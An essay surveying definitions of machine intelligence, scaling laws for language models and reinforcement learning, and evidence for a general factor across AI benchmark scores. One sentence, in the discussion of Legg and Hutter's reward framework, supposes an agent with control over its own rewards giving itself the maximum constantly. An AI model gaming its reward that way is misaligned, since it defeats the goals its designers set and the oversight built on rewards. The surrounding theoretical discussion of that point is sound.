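Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence doesn't deduct anything for what a designer has built into a program. If one program follows a strategy that its designer wrote for a particular game, and another worked out the same strategy in an afternoon, they get equal credit once they play equally well. Legg and Hutter say they would even accept an impossibly large look-up table of ready-made answers as intelligent, provided it succeeded in a wide range of environments. Their measure does favour fast learners to some extent, because slow learners miss out on rewards while they learn.

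François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought this was a serious omission. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone reveals little about a system's ability to deal with something new. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, the credit for reaching a given level of skill at a task is:

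generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it has received since. A system's intelligence is its average credit over a chosen range of tasks.

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, which is evidence that they could learn other things. A chess program may play well without being able to learn at all, in which case, Chollet says, the intelligence belongs to the people who designed it.

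Chollet rejects both traditional pictures of the mind, as a collection of special-purpose programs and as a blank slate. He also denies that human intelligence is universal. In his view, people are general only within the range of problems suited to human minds. For example, they are good at finding a short route through a set of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. Legg and Hutter similarly describe much of the human brain as specialised for processing sensory information, and suggest that people might not score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms.

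Chollet's definition suits the comparison between children and language models better than Legg and Hutter's does. It adjusts for priors, including what people inherit, so it counts people as more intelligent if they need less data because they learn more efficiently, but not if they only inherit more. But applying it requires knowing how much people inherit, which is the point in dispute. Chollet also measures information by the length of programs, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either. He dealt with this by creating ARC, a benchmark whose puzzles draw on a short list of basic priors. AI scores on later versions have risen steeply.

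The better definition depends partly on what we want to know. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when a system exists only to perform a particular task. Efficiency matters more when we want to predict how a system will handle tasks its designers didn't foresee.

### Is human-like learning intractable?

Even a correct formula might describe something that nobody could build. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a form of computation. But they argue that creating human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computation required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. They describe any AI systems built in the near future as decoys at best.

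Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample situations together with the ways people behave in them, and must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that responds appropriately to new situations slightly more often than guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues show that an efficient method for this task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, we are given examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and we know that either some short program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Deciding which is true is intractable, so Ingenia's task must be too.

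Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The connection to Perfect-vs-Chance holds only if Ingenia's method works for every set of examples that a computer could efficiently generate. Human behaviour is just one source of examples, and it is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A method could learn from human behaviour but fail on examples from a code designed to be unbreakable.

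Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work just as well if we replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It would then show that no system can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to separate bright images from dark ones. The proof establishes only that some rules are easy to follow but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists already knew.

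The error resembles the misuse of the no-free-lunch theorems, since both arguments apply a result about all possible problems to the problems of one world. Guerzhoy's reply is convincing, but he says he has not proved the opposite. The structure of human behaviour may or may not make it feasible to learn. To prove that learning it is infeasible, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that no suitable inductive bias exists.

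The formal problem also requires a program to do only slightly better than guessing, and language models far exceed that when they predict human writing. A defender could reply that no single model can refute the theorem, because it is about how the resources needed grow as situations become more complicated. But the resources needed to learn from actual human behaviour would then have to be measured.

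### Uses that nobody can list

A different argument is that no algorithm could have general intelligence, however much computation it used. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) begins with affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to something with goals. A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door open or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can power a car, serve as a paperweight or crack coconuts. Nobody could list all the uses of either object in advance, or deduce from an engine block's use as a paperweight that it would also crack coconuts.

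Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm can draw conclusions only from objects and properties that somebody has defined for it. They compare its world to a set of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, but only those the bricks allow. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can ignore those limits. They conclude that "Algorithms cannot jury-rig", or improvise solutions from whatever is at hand.

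Even if nobody can list the uses, it doesn't follow that no algorithm can find them, because a program can produce answers that appear on no list. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could discover the coconut method if it knew that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when hit against them, and that coconuts are breakable. They object that somebody would have to supply these facts. But a system that learns can acquire general facts like these from data and apply them to combinations nobody has considered.

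Using tape and cutters isn't necessarily beyond computation either, because a detailed enough simulation of the materials would include what happens when somebody cuts them. Legg and Hutter note that every known physical law is computable, in the sense that a computer could in principle calculate the probabilities of what happens next. If that holds for living things too, an algorithm could in principle reproduce their improvisation. Roli and colleagues have to deny this, and they claim that some of the behaviour of organisms is not computable. The difficulty of listing uses in advance isn't enough to establish such a strong claim.

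Roli and colleagues also argue that algorithms can't want anything. An organism maintains and repairs itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and this gives it goals of its own. Jaeger (2023) develops this contrast in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. Roli and colleagues add that an algorithm's inputs fully determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from the history of its internal organisation. One commenter in an online discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replied that a language model has plenty of such history in its weights and in the text it is working on. This is a fair answer to the point about history, but it doesn't show that a language model can want anything.

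In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment supplies the reward, so an agent can be extremely capable without choosing its own goals. They admit that this is artificial, because people judge for themselves whether events are good or bad. But an agent with full control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time. Their formula is incomplete if general intelligence has to include choosing one's own goals. But if general intelligence means the ability to solve a wide range of problems, being given its goals doesn't limit how intelligent an agent can be.

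Roli and colleagues also argued that mathematical discovery depends on insights that aren't algorithmic. They quoted Andrew Wiles, who described proving Fermat's last theorem as stumbling through a series of dark rooms in search of the light switches. Freethink's *Where AI and organisms differ and what it means for AGI*, a popular summary of their argument, gave a solution to the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what algorithms could produce if mathematicians relied on logic alone. Their argument was tested in November 2026, when an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis. Roli and colleagues had picked mathematics to show that even a rule-based activity needs more than an algorithm, which weakens the possible defence that mathematics has fixed rules, like LEGO. Defenders could also say that people chose the problem.

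### What engineers can do with a formula

Legg and Hutter defend an uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing intelligence with randomness. A truly random sequence has no pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, but statisticians can check for a great many. Randomness shouldn't be defined as passing those checks, because somebody could design a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, a developer could build a system that did well on every existing benchmark and little else. A definition independent of the benchmarks explains why this would be a failure.

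The formula also suggests how to build a better test. Engineers could generate random programs to serve as environments, run an agent in each and give more weight to its results in the shorter ones. They could replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that is computable because it also counts running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) developed a prototype and used it to compare several artificial agents. In an earlier test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, people or machines continue sequences, each rated by a computable measure of complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j is rated 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x is rated 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves two simpler sequences. Such tests still depend on a choice of language, but the choice is explicit.

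Studying an agent that cannot be built can still reveal problems in real systems. Leike and Hutter note that their result also applies to other reinforcement learning agents that begin with fixed probabilities for different environments and act to maximise expected reward. An engineer building such an agent therefore has reason to worry about exploration, however much compute is available.

The closest link to current AI is the connection between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next character a probability of *p*, a suitable code can store that character in about −log₂ *p* bits. The loss in language modelling is the same quantity in different units, so lowering it shortens the description of the text. Karpathy's small model of first names, for example, goes from about 4.75 bits per character to about 3.4 during training. A full count would also include the size of the model,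 as Goldblum and colleagues' calculations do. Pre-training therefore approximates, with an ordinary amount of computation, something that Solomonoff induction does perfectly.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter discussed a proposal to use text compression as a test of AI. The best programs could then compress English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people's predictions corresponded to about 1 bit. They reported the objection that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. Language models have since weakened that objection considerably, because pre-training on text prediction gave them abilities in a wide range of subjects. But Solomonoff's theory didn't specify which network to use or how to train it, and the transformer appeared more than 50 years after he published the theory.

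## What does it show that one training recipe keeps improving with scale?

When developers train a text transformer with more parameters, data and compute, its loss falls by an amount they can estimate beforehand. This is probably the best evidence so far for a single recipe for intelligence. It shows that one training procedure can keep producing better systems without anybody designing what they know. It is much weaker evidence that the systems' abilities have one thing in common, or that no other procedure would work.

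### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. If researchers assume a fixed amount of computation, adding human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a system. This helps at first, but the benefit levels off, and the added knowledge can make it harder to use more computation later.

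Chess is his first example. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

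Sutton concluded that researchers should favour search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation. He also argued that, because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents and build only the methods that can find those contents.

Sutton denies that there is a simple fixed design and trusts a training recipe instead. Minsky and Tooby could agree that there is no such design. But Tooby wanted engineers to build many specialised intelligences, whereas Sutton wants them to build a system that discovers whatever specialised knowledge it needs.

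But a general method doesn't have to be simple. In his 2026 conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said "you need fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. The vision networks he praised in 2019 also have some knowledge built in, since they are designed to detect the same patterns everywhere in an image. And his examples are all successes, as are Nielsen's from the history of science.

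Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are a positive example of the lesson because training on the internet let developers use far more computation than before. He also considers them a negative example because they depend on the internet's finite store of human knowledge, which he expects to hold them back eventually. Developers now also train models on synthetic data, which programs generate, but Javed pointed out that people still decide which synthetic data are good. When the interviewer suggested that the loss could be used to judge this, Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers went on holiday.

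### The Chinchilla law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss follows a power law. Each time developers multiply the model's size by some factor, the part of the loss that they can still remove shrinks by the same proportion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their methods was to fit this equation to the final losses:

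L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss of an ideal predictor, which would still make errors because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

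Kaplan's group had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher (70 billion, down from 280 billion) and more than four times as much training data (1.4 trillion tokens, up from 300 billion).

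| | Constant | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, published equation | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, published equation | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla, re-estimated equation | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

A loss of 1.94 means a model is about as uncertain as if it were guessing evenly among seven tokens. The predicted losses of the two models differ by only 0.05, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. The equation predicts loss, not ability, so the researchers could not have used it to predict that gain.

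The equation also implies steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the size term by 21%. Halving the size term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

The last row of the table comes from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, fitted the equation again and got different constants:

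L = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

They found two mistakes in the original. The published version rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to distort the predictions. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The original equation implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new one implies about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla.

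The correction hardly changes Chinchilla's predicted loss, but it cuts the loss that further scaling could remove by more than a third, from about 0.25 to 0.16. Two equations can therefore predict nearly the same loss for an existing model but different gains from a larger one.

Later checks have supported the main finding, that parameters and data should grow together. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data points from a figure again and reached the same conclusion, but with an uncertainty over 40 times wider than Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the fixed ratio of tokens to parameters is less a deep principle than a result of the exponents for parameters and data happening to be almost equal, which keeps the ratio roughly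 constant.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter is also not always the best choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users has reason to train one on more tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or over 200 per parameter.

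### Where smooth curves come from

A smooth scaling curve doesn't show that a system is acquiring general intelligence, because such curves also appear in trivial tasks. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) report one in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 lines and generated sequences by moving from point to point along randomly chosen lines. They then trained small transformers to predict the next point.

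Counting how often each point follows each other point is enough to do this well, and it requires no understanding. The transformers' loss still followed power laws in both model size and data, with fits nearly as good as, or better than, those for natural language.

Barkeshli and colleagues chose this task because many theorists trace scaling laws to power laws in the data. The best known is Zipf's law, which describes how quickly word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. The random sequences in this task contain no power laws, so a scaling law can't require them.

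It may still explain the scaling laws of language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives one from Zipf's law through intermediate steps, including how fast new words appear as a text gets longer. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) went further and predicted the data exponent. They measured how quickly the relationship between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token is to predict with more context. Using only these two statistics and no fitted parameters, they closely predicted how the loss of two kinds of transformer would fall with more training data on two collections of text.

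If they are right, the exponent depends mainly on the structure of language, not on a special property of the learner. A steady curve would then be weaker evidence that developers have found the principle of intelligence.

### Many skills behind one curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how a smooth scaling curve could come from many separate skills. They suppose that predicting text requires many pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.

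Number the skills from the most to the least often needed, and suppose that the frequency of skill *k* is proportional to:

k^−(1 + a)

where *a* is a positive number. Suppose also that lacking a skill costs the same amount of loss each time the model needs it. A model that has learned the first *n* skills then loses only on the rest, so its remaining loss is proportional to the sum of all the frequencies after the *n*th. For large *n*, that sum is close to an integral:

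∫ from n to ∞ of k^−(1 + a) dk = n^−a ÷ a

The remaining loss is therefore proportional to n^−a, which is a power law. If *a* is 1, a model with ten times as many skills has about a tenth of the remaining loss. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size, so the remaining loss is a power law in it too.

Data work slightly differently, because a model needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill. Rarer skills need more text to provide enough examples, and the exponent for data is *a* ÷ (1 + *a*). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends this theoretical model to limited data and assumes that rereading the same text adds no new rare skills.

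Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 parts. In each part, a network had to compute whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 binary digits was odd or even. The frequencies of the parts followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, but they learned each part quite suddenly once they were large enough.

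The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 of a small model's correct predictions by which parameters each one depended on. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, which is within the uncertainty of at least 0.2. As models grew, their predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes instead of all at once, so each of those predictions would have to depend on several quanta. The researchers admit that it might be simpler to suppose learning is gradual.

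Another test of the quanta model is whether it can predict the data exponent from the size exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues' size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.34 ÷ 1.34, or 0.25, not far from their published 0.28. But the re-estimated size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, while the re-estimated data exponent is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar error, that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which finishing one skill sets off the learning of the next. That model predicts equal exponents, which is closer to the re-estimated values.

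Skills probably depend on one another in other ways too. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quanta model for treating them as independent. A model may also make progress before its performance improves. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), transformers gradually learned useful internal features while still performing badly, then suddenly mastered the task.

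We would expect smooth scaling whether a model is improving one ability or adding thousands. The quanta model's artificial task has 500 separate skills and produces a smooth curve, whether or not the quanta model is right about language. Predicting the random hops of Barkeshli and colleagues takes only one operation, counting, and also produces a smooth curve. One could call each probability in the table a separate fact, but that only shows how hard it is to count abilities from outside. Michaud and colleagues compare quanta to the agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. If they are right, one training recipe produces the kind of mind that Minsky described.

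### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) studying it, mostly on mathematics problems. They measured the share of answers that a model got right on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. This pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

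pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B is about 2 for the paper's best recipe. At that value, a model has made 80% of its eventual gain at 2M and 94% at 4M, so improvement can be fast and then almost stop.

The curve was still predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the next 50,000.

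An S-shape is partly due to the measure, since no pass rate can exceed 100%. But the ceilings were well below 100% and depended on the recipe. With one earlier recipe, doing the calculations in the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models and longer answers also raised it. Some methods that were ahead at first had lower ceilings and fell behind later. The ceilings may also depend on the training problems, because more compute in these experiments meant more passes over the same set of about 53,000.

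Khatri and colleagues' best recipe, ScaleRL, combined existing techniques, including a way to keep chips from standing idle, a rule for cutting off long answers, and a filter for problems that had become too easy. When the researchers removed one technique at a time, the performance ceiling hardly moved, though training usually became less efficient. The techniques look more like good engineering than a principle of intelligence, and the many small choices make a difference together.

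A curve's close fit to the training so far doesn't show whether performance is about to level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps of training almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler curve, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off.

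The predictions were also less reliable outside mathematics. Qwen and Gemma were given the same mathematical training, and on many other tasks it raised one model's scores and lowered the other's. A model can improve steadily in the subject it is trained on without becoming more capable in general.

Part of the gain seems to come from choosing better among strategies the model already had. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to 240 questions before and after training and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though some of these strategies may have been rare rather than new. On several mathematics tests, training made the first attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the share of problems the model could solve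 at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task the original model seldom solved, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

Reinforcement learning therefore builds on what a model learns in pre-training, and its results depend on the tasks and scoring that people choose. A complete training recipe would have to include both stages and those choices.

### Could a thousand lines be enough?

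Nielsen forecast that no thousand-line program would implement artificial intelligence, by which he meant machines that match or exceed human thinking. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he made a similar forecast about any "really easily-described neural network". Whether these forecasts have held up depends on what counts as part of the program. The table uses Chinchilla as an example and assumes 50 characters per line and two bytes per parameter.

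| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's 200-line training program | 10 kilobytes |
| Nielsen's limit of 1,000 lines | 50 kilobytes |
| Chinchilla's trained parameters | 140 gigabytes |
| The distinct text that Chinchilla learned from | 5 terabytes |

If the program has to contain the finished mind, Nielsen's claim stands. Chinchilla's parameters would fill about 2.8 billion lines. They might have a much shorter description, but nobody knows of one. The training program, its random starting values and the training text would together specify them, but the text alone is about 35 times the size of the parameters.

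If the program only has to describe how the system learns, the forecast looks too pessimistic, because a few hundred lines are enough for the core of pre-training. But those lines leave out the text and much else, including the decisions about which text to use. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 45% of Chinchilla's training data from one collection of web pages, 30% from books and 4% from computer code. Wikipedia made up only 1%, but the model went through it more than three times. People chose these proportions, and the equation for loss treats them as fixed.

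The short program also leaves out what developers need to run it at scale. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations, which would take nearly two billion years at 10 million operations a second, a plausible speed for plain Python. Developers need chips and a large body of software to make the procedure practical, and many smaller experiments to choose its settings. For pre-training, Karpathy's phrase "just efficiency" fairly describes much of this. It fits reinforcement learning less well, since Khatri and colleagues found that numerical precision could change the performance ceiling itself.

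A short program comes closest to being enough when it can generate its own experience. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go fit on a page, so a learning method, those rules and enough computation are nearly the whole recipe. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he felt vindicated by this result, but also that a little program for generating data can only produce "a small world". If he is right, a general intelligence must get most of its knowledge from outside the program.

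### One recipe's law

A scaling law describes the recipe researchers used to measure it. When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning schedule to the length of each run, among other changes, they gave different advice from Kaplan's group, though both groups trained transformers to predict text. They also cite earlier work in which letting a model look up passages as it reads had about the same effect as ten times more training data. Better algorithms can change the constants in a scaling law, the exponents or both.

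Current recipes may use data poorly. Solomonoff's perfect predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes on a program-generated sequence, so the upper limit on its average error halves each time the data doubles. A similar result holds when the sequence is partly random. Doubling the data reduces Chinchilla's data term by only 18% with the published exponent, or 22% with the re-estimated one. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Solomonoff's method needs unlimited computation, and because language may draw on so much knowledge of the world that even a perfect predictor would keep finding more to learn. But it leaves open the possibility of a better recipe, and Ganguli also expects that much more efficient scaling is possible. He compares the 20 watts a brain runs on with the tens of megawatts that training a language model can take.

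To show that the transformer recipe was the only one that worked, researchers would have to test its rivals at a comparable scale. Small trials are a poor substitute. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better early on ended up behind. Few laboratories will pay for a large run of a method that does worse in small runs, so a recipe that starts poorly but would excel at scale could easily go unnoticed.

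## Do current AI systems have one general ability or many separate ones?

Researchers can't tell from a smooth scaling curve whether a model is improving one ability or adding thousands, so they have tried two other approaches. Some have applied the statistics of human intelligence testing to AI and found that models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, more consistently than people do. Others have traced the calculations inside a network and found many separate mechanisms, some of which serve several tasks.

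### How to calculate a general factor

Psychologists start with a table of scores, with a row for each person and a column for each test. They rescale each column to have an average of 0 and the same spread, then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that these correlations tend to be positive. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person. This sum is called the first principal component, and the share of the total variation it explains is a common measure of the general factor's strength.

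If *K* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the first component explains this share of the variation:

r + (1 − r) ÷ K

When five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the general factor accounts for 60% of the variance in scores, compared with 20% when the tests are unrelated. The general factor therefore summarizes the correlations and adds no information about their cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric g", which is this statistic, from "psychological g", a single capacity that would explain why the scores are correlated.

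The calculation also ignores whether scores are higher on one test than another, because rescaling removes each test's average. Suppose every model scored over 90% in algebra and under 2% in planning, but the algebra scores predicted the planning scores perfectly. The first component would explain all the variation, even though the models could barely plan.

### Models that do well at everything

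Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, treated language models as the people taking the tests. He collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Developers had never published many of the scores, so more than half of his table was empty. His main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five of these benchmarks:

- MMLU, the exams in many subjects that Hoffmann and colleagues used to test Chinchilla
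- GSM8K, which has school-level arithmetic problems
- MATH, which has competition mathematics
- HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs
- GPQA Diamond, which has advanced science questions

The first component explained 90% of the variation. In people, it typically explains 40–60%.

Larger samples give lower figures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance across 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The three analyses used different statistical methods, so their percentages are only roughly comparable, but all found one dominant factor.

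Ilić and Gignac suggested two reasons why the factor is stronger in models than in people. People get tired and lose concentration during long tests, which makes their scores less consistent. The models' tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full set of human tests. They called their result "artificial general achievement" rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because they had no tests of spatial ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* describes the strong factor it found as a limitation of current testing, since many popular benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

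### Why the scores rise together

One reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of his five benchmarks. To remove this effect, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component still explained 77% of the remaining variation, so models that were above the line on one benchmark tended to be above it on the others too.

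Models from the same month also differ in size and in the compute and data used to train them. Krakauer points out that their developers draw on overlapping collections of internet text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that a benchmark score always reflects both a model's capacity and its exposure to relevant material. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks an ability or never encountered the material. A developer who collected more text of every kind could raise a model's scores on every test.

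Separate skills could produce a strong general factor if networks learn them in roughly the same order, as the quanta model supposes. Suppose the skills are listed in that order, three models have learned the first 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and each benchmark tests a different selection from the whole list. The model with 3,000 skills will score highest on every benchmark, and the model with 1,000 will score lowest. This can happen even if the benchmarks share no skills, so it is an even simpler explanation of a general factor than Thomson's, which relies on overlapping mechanisms.

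We should therefore expect a strong general factor whenever developers use much the same training recipe at different scales. Such a factor is some evidence that one recipe can improve many abilities together, but it is very little evidence about whether the finished system has one main mechanism or thousands.

### Did the general factor fall?

Krakauer also claims that the general factor has weakened as developers' methods have diverged. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

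| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, every laboratory in the second period was training larger models on more data, and the models' abilities rose together. The last period began with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through many steps before answering. In this period, a second component explained about 35% of the variation. Krakauer thinks it separates models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a wide range of facts.

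The last row of the table is very weak evidence, as Krakauer acknowledges, because it covers only four models. Four models can differ in only three independent ways, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. To test the larger groups against chance, Krakauer shuffled the scores 10,000 times. With seven models and five benchmarks, the first component explained more than 58% of the variation in about one shuffle in 20. He could not run this test on the last four models, and wherever he could run it, the second component was no larger than chance would explain. When he instead added models to the analysis one by one in order of release, the first component on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

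His case for a smaller fall is stronger. On all five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation in the second period and 77% in the third. Release date can't explain much of this, because the third period lasted only about six months. But each period had only seven models, which makes it hard to distinguish a correlation of 0.9 from one of 0.7. Some of the benchmarks were also becoming too easy. Once most models score above 90%, chance differences make up more of the variation in scores, so correlations can fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

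Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the 19 models' scores on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the subtraction would produce almost the same average even if they didn't. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the general factor, so subtracting it makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. A model that is above its own level on one test therefore has to be below it on another, and five sets of scores that cancel out this way have an average correlation of about −¼.

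Two pairs of benchmarks were exceptions and still had positive correlations, MATH with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). These correlations suggest two groups of abilities, which Krakauer calls reasoning and execution. The grouping may not be permanent, though, since the correlation within the reasoning group fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

### The same model with and without its memory

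The models of late 2026 are very capable but still uneven. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The model scored lower, 72.6%, on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, although most people would find that easier than the mathematics.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's released benchmarks, is designed to measure general ability directly. It places an AI agent in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, and an agent's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people.

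The scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other, adapted to each developer's models, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows ARC Prize's best results for GPT-6 Astra and the results for two later models reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

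| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

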